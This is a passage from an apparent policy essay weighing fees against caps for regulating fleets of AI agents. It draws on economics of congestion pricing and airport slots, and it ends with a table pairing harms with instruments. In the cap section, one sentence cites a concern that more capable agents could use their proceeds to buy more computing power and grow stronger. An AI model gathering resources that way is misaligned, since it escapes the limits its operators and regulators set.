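Near capacity, the fee can let in 83 agents too many, and each does more harm than the one before. Far below capacity, the harm from extra agents is only slightly greater than the fees they pay, and a cap would turn away useful ones. A fee on the busy site is probably more dangerous than the example suggests, because a real server can fail suddenly instead of slowing down steadily.

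Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of planes. Ordering airlines to supply them would be inefficient, since some could do it more cheaply than others. But offering a price might bring too few planes, which would be disastrous.

#### What changes the result

Uncertainty about the harm from agents does not affect the choice between a fee and a cap unless it is linked to uncertainty about the cost of limiting them. On a ticket site the two are linked, because agents earn most when a popular concert goes on sale, which is also when the servers are busiest. A fixed fee would let in the most agents at that time, which strengthens the case for a cap.

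A fee has an advantage over a cap when there are many independent operators, because those whose agents earn least drop out first. This advantage shrinks if the operators use similar technology and their costs rise and fall together.

A regulator that can keep adjusting the fee also has less need for a cap. *Congestion Tolling* (Seshadri, de Palma and Ben-Akiva, 2021) compares road tolls with tradable permits to drive. It finds the two equivalent if the authority can adapt both from day to day; otherwise, permits did better in simulations with severe congestion and high, variable demand. *Airport congestion management under uncertainty* (2010) finds that charges are best for a single airport in a simple linear model, but a fixed number of take-off and landing slots may be better when congestion costs rise more sharply.

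Most road tolls cannot change quickly enough to match this ideal. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026) notes that fully dynamic tolls remain largely infeasible and that most cities use simpler, often fixed ones. A website could change its price every minute, and software agents could respond at once, so fees may work better online than on roads.

### The case for a cap

Supporters of quantity limits value them because they are simple and visible. Kang's *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) summarises work by Glaeser and Shleifer, who argue that such limits make violations easier to detect and so cheaper to punish. If a town allows 200 delivery robots, an inspector can check compliance by counting them, but would need trip records to check that operators had paid a fee per delivery. This argument is much weaker online, where agents are hard to count.

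A cap can also work before anyone understands the fault. Weitzman suspects that planners will often prefer quantities because they are better at avoiding "very bad planning mistakes". Kang reaches a similar conclusion for a regulator that knows the average harm but not who causes it. Suppose 99 operators run one agent each and another runs 50, and the regulator knows only that harm per agent, averaged across the 100 operators, is $1 a day. If all agents are equally harmful, the total is $149 a day. If only the large operator's agents are harmful, each does $100 of harm, and the total is $5,000. A limit of ten agents per operator reduces that worst case to $1,000, whereas a fee reduces it only if the large operator chooses to run fewer agents.

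Kang's result supports a ceiling for each operator more than a cap on the total. It also depends on the regulator not knowing how harm per agent varies with use. If the regulator knew that heavier users tended to do less harm per agent, perhaps because they tested their agents more carefully, a uniform fee equal to the average harm would be best. Kaplow and Shavell argue that more flexible prices, such as a fee that rises with each extra agent, can do better than quantity limits. Kang allows for such prices and still finds that a ceiling is best in the worst case. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to plan for the worst case or the average one.

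Finally, a cap can provide time to act, which was arXiv's reason for limiting submissions. But temporary limits tend to stay, as with New York's 12-month pause on new vehicle licences, which has lasted since 2018. A regulator that uses a cap this way should therefore set an expiry date and say what it will do in the meantime.

### The case against a cap

Critics call caps blunt because caps ignore differences in risk. The business aviation association NBAA made this complaint about the proposed US limits on drone fleets. A cap can also leave places with companies that earn less from them than others would. Suppose a city divides 100 places equally between two companies, one whose agents earn $20 a day each and one whose agents earn $5. Together, the agents earn $1,250 a day. If the first company had all 100 places, its agents would earn $2,000 a day.

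One option is to let companies trade their places under the cap. *Slot-Based Approaches to Airport Congestion Management* (2008) finds that trading or auctioning a fixed number of slots can be efficient, while selling them at a uniform price gives large airlines too few flights and small ones too many. If companies could trade places for pricing agents, the number each company could hold would need the same limit as in an auction.

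Caps also tend to favour companies that already hold places. *How (Grandfathered) Slots Can Be a First-best Policy for a Congested Airport* observes that airports hardly ever use congestion prices, possibly because these would make airlines pay more, whereas slots need not. Existing companies may therefore support a cap that lets them keep their places for free. Selling places for limited terms and reserving some for newcomers would reduce this advantage, but existing companies could then stop supporting the cap.

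A cap may concentrate a market on one model. Reed and colleagues, like Nagaraj and Lee, warn about dependence on a few AI providers, though not in connection with caps. If large operators win most of the places and choose the same model, a cap makes that dependence worse. A regulator can guard against this by also limiting each model's share of the places. With 300 places and a limit of 40% per model, no more than 120 agents could run on the same model.

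A cap that forces operators to run fewer agents also gives them a reason to make each one more powerful. If a cap halves a fleet from 1,000 agents to 500 and operators raise each agent's spending limit from $500 to $1,500, the largest possible loss rises from $500,000 to $750,000. Reid and colleagues also cite evidence that more capable agents get better deals when negotiating with weaker ones, and a concern that they could use the proceeds to buy more computing power and become even stronger. An authority limit would stop operators from raising the spending limits, but not from choosing more capable models.

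### Matching the instrument to the harm

| Harm | Instrument to try first | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Overload, system near capacity | Rate limit, or a cap if each agent's demand is fixed | Automatic slowdown |
| Overload, system far below capacity | Fee per action | Rate limit for sudden surges |
| Common shock from a bad update | Staggered updates | Cap based on how many failures people can clear up |
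| Common shock from a shared model or service | Share limit | Tested switch to a second supplier |
| Contagion | Limits on contacts and authority | Cap, if contacts grow with the number of agents |
| Collusion | Minimum number of independent sellers | Share limit on each pricing vendor |
| Mistakes by agents or attacks on them | Authority limit | Total budget for each operator |
| A fault nobody yet understands | Temporary cap with an expiry date | Automatic pause, if agents can stop safely |
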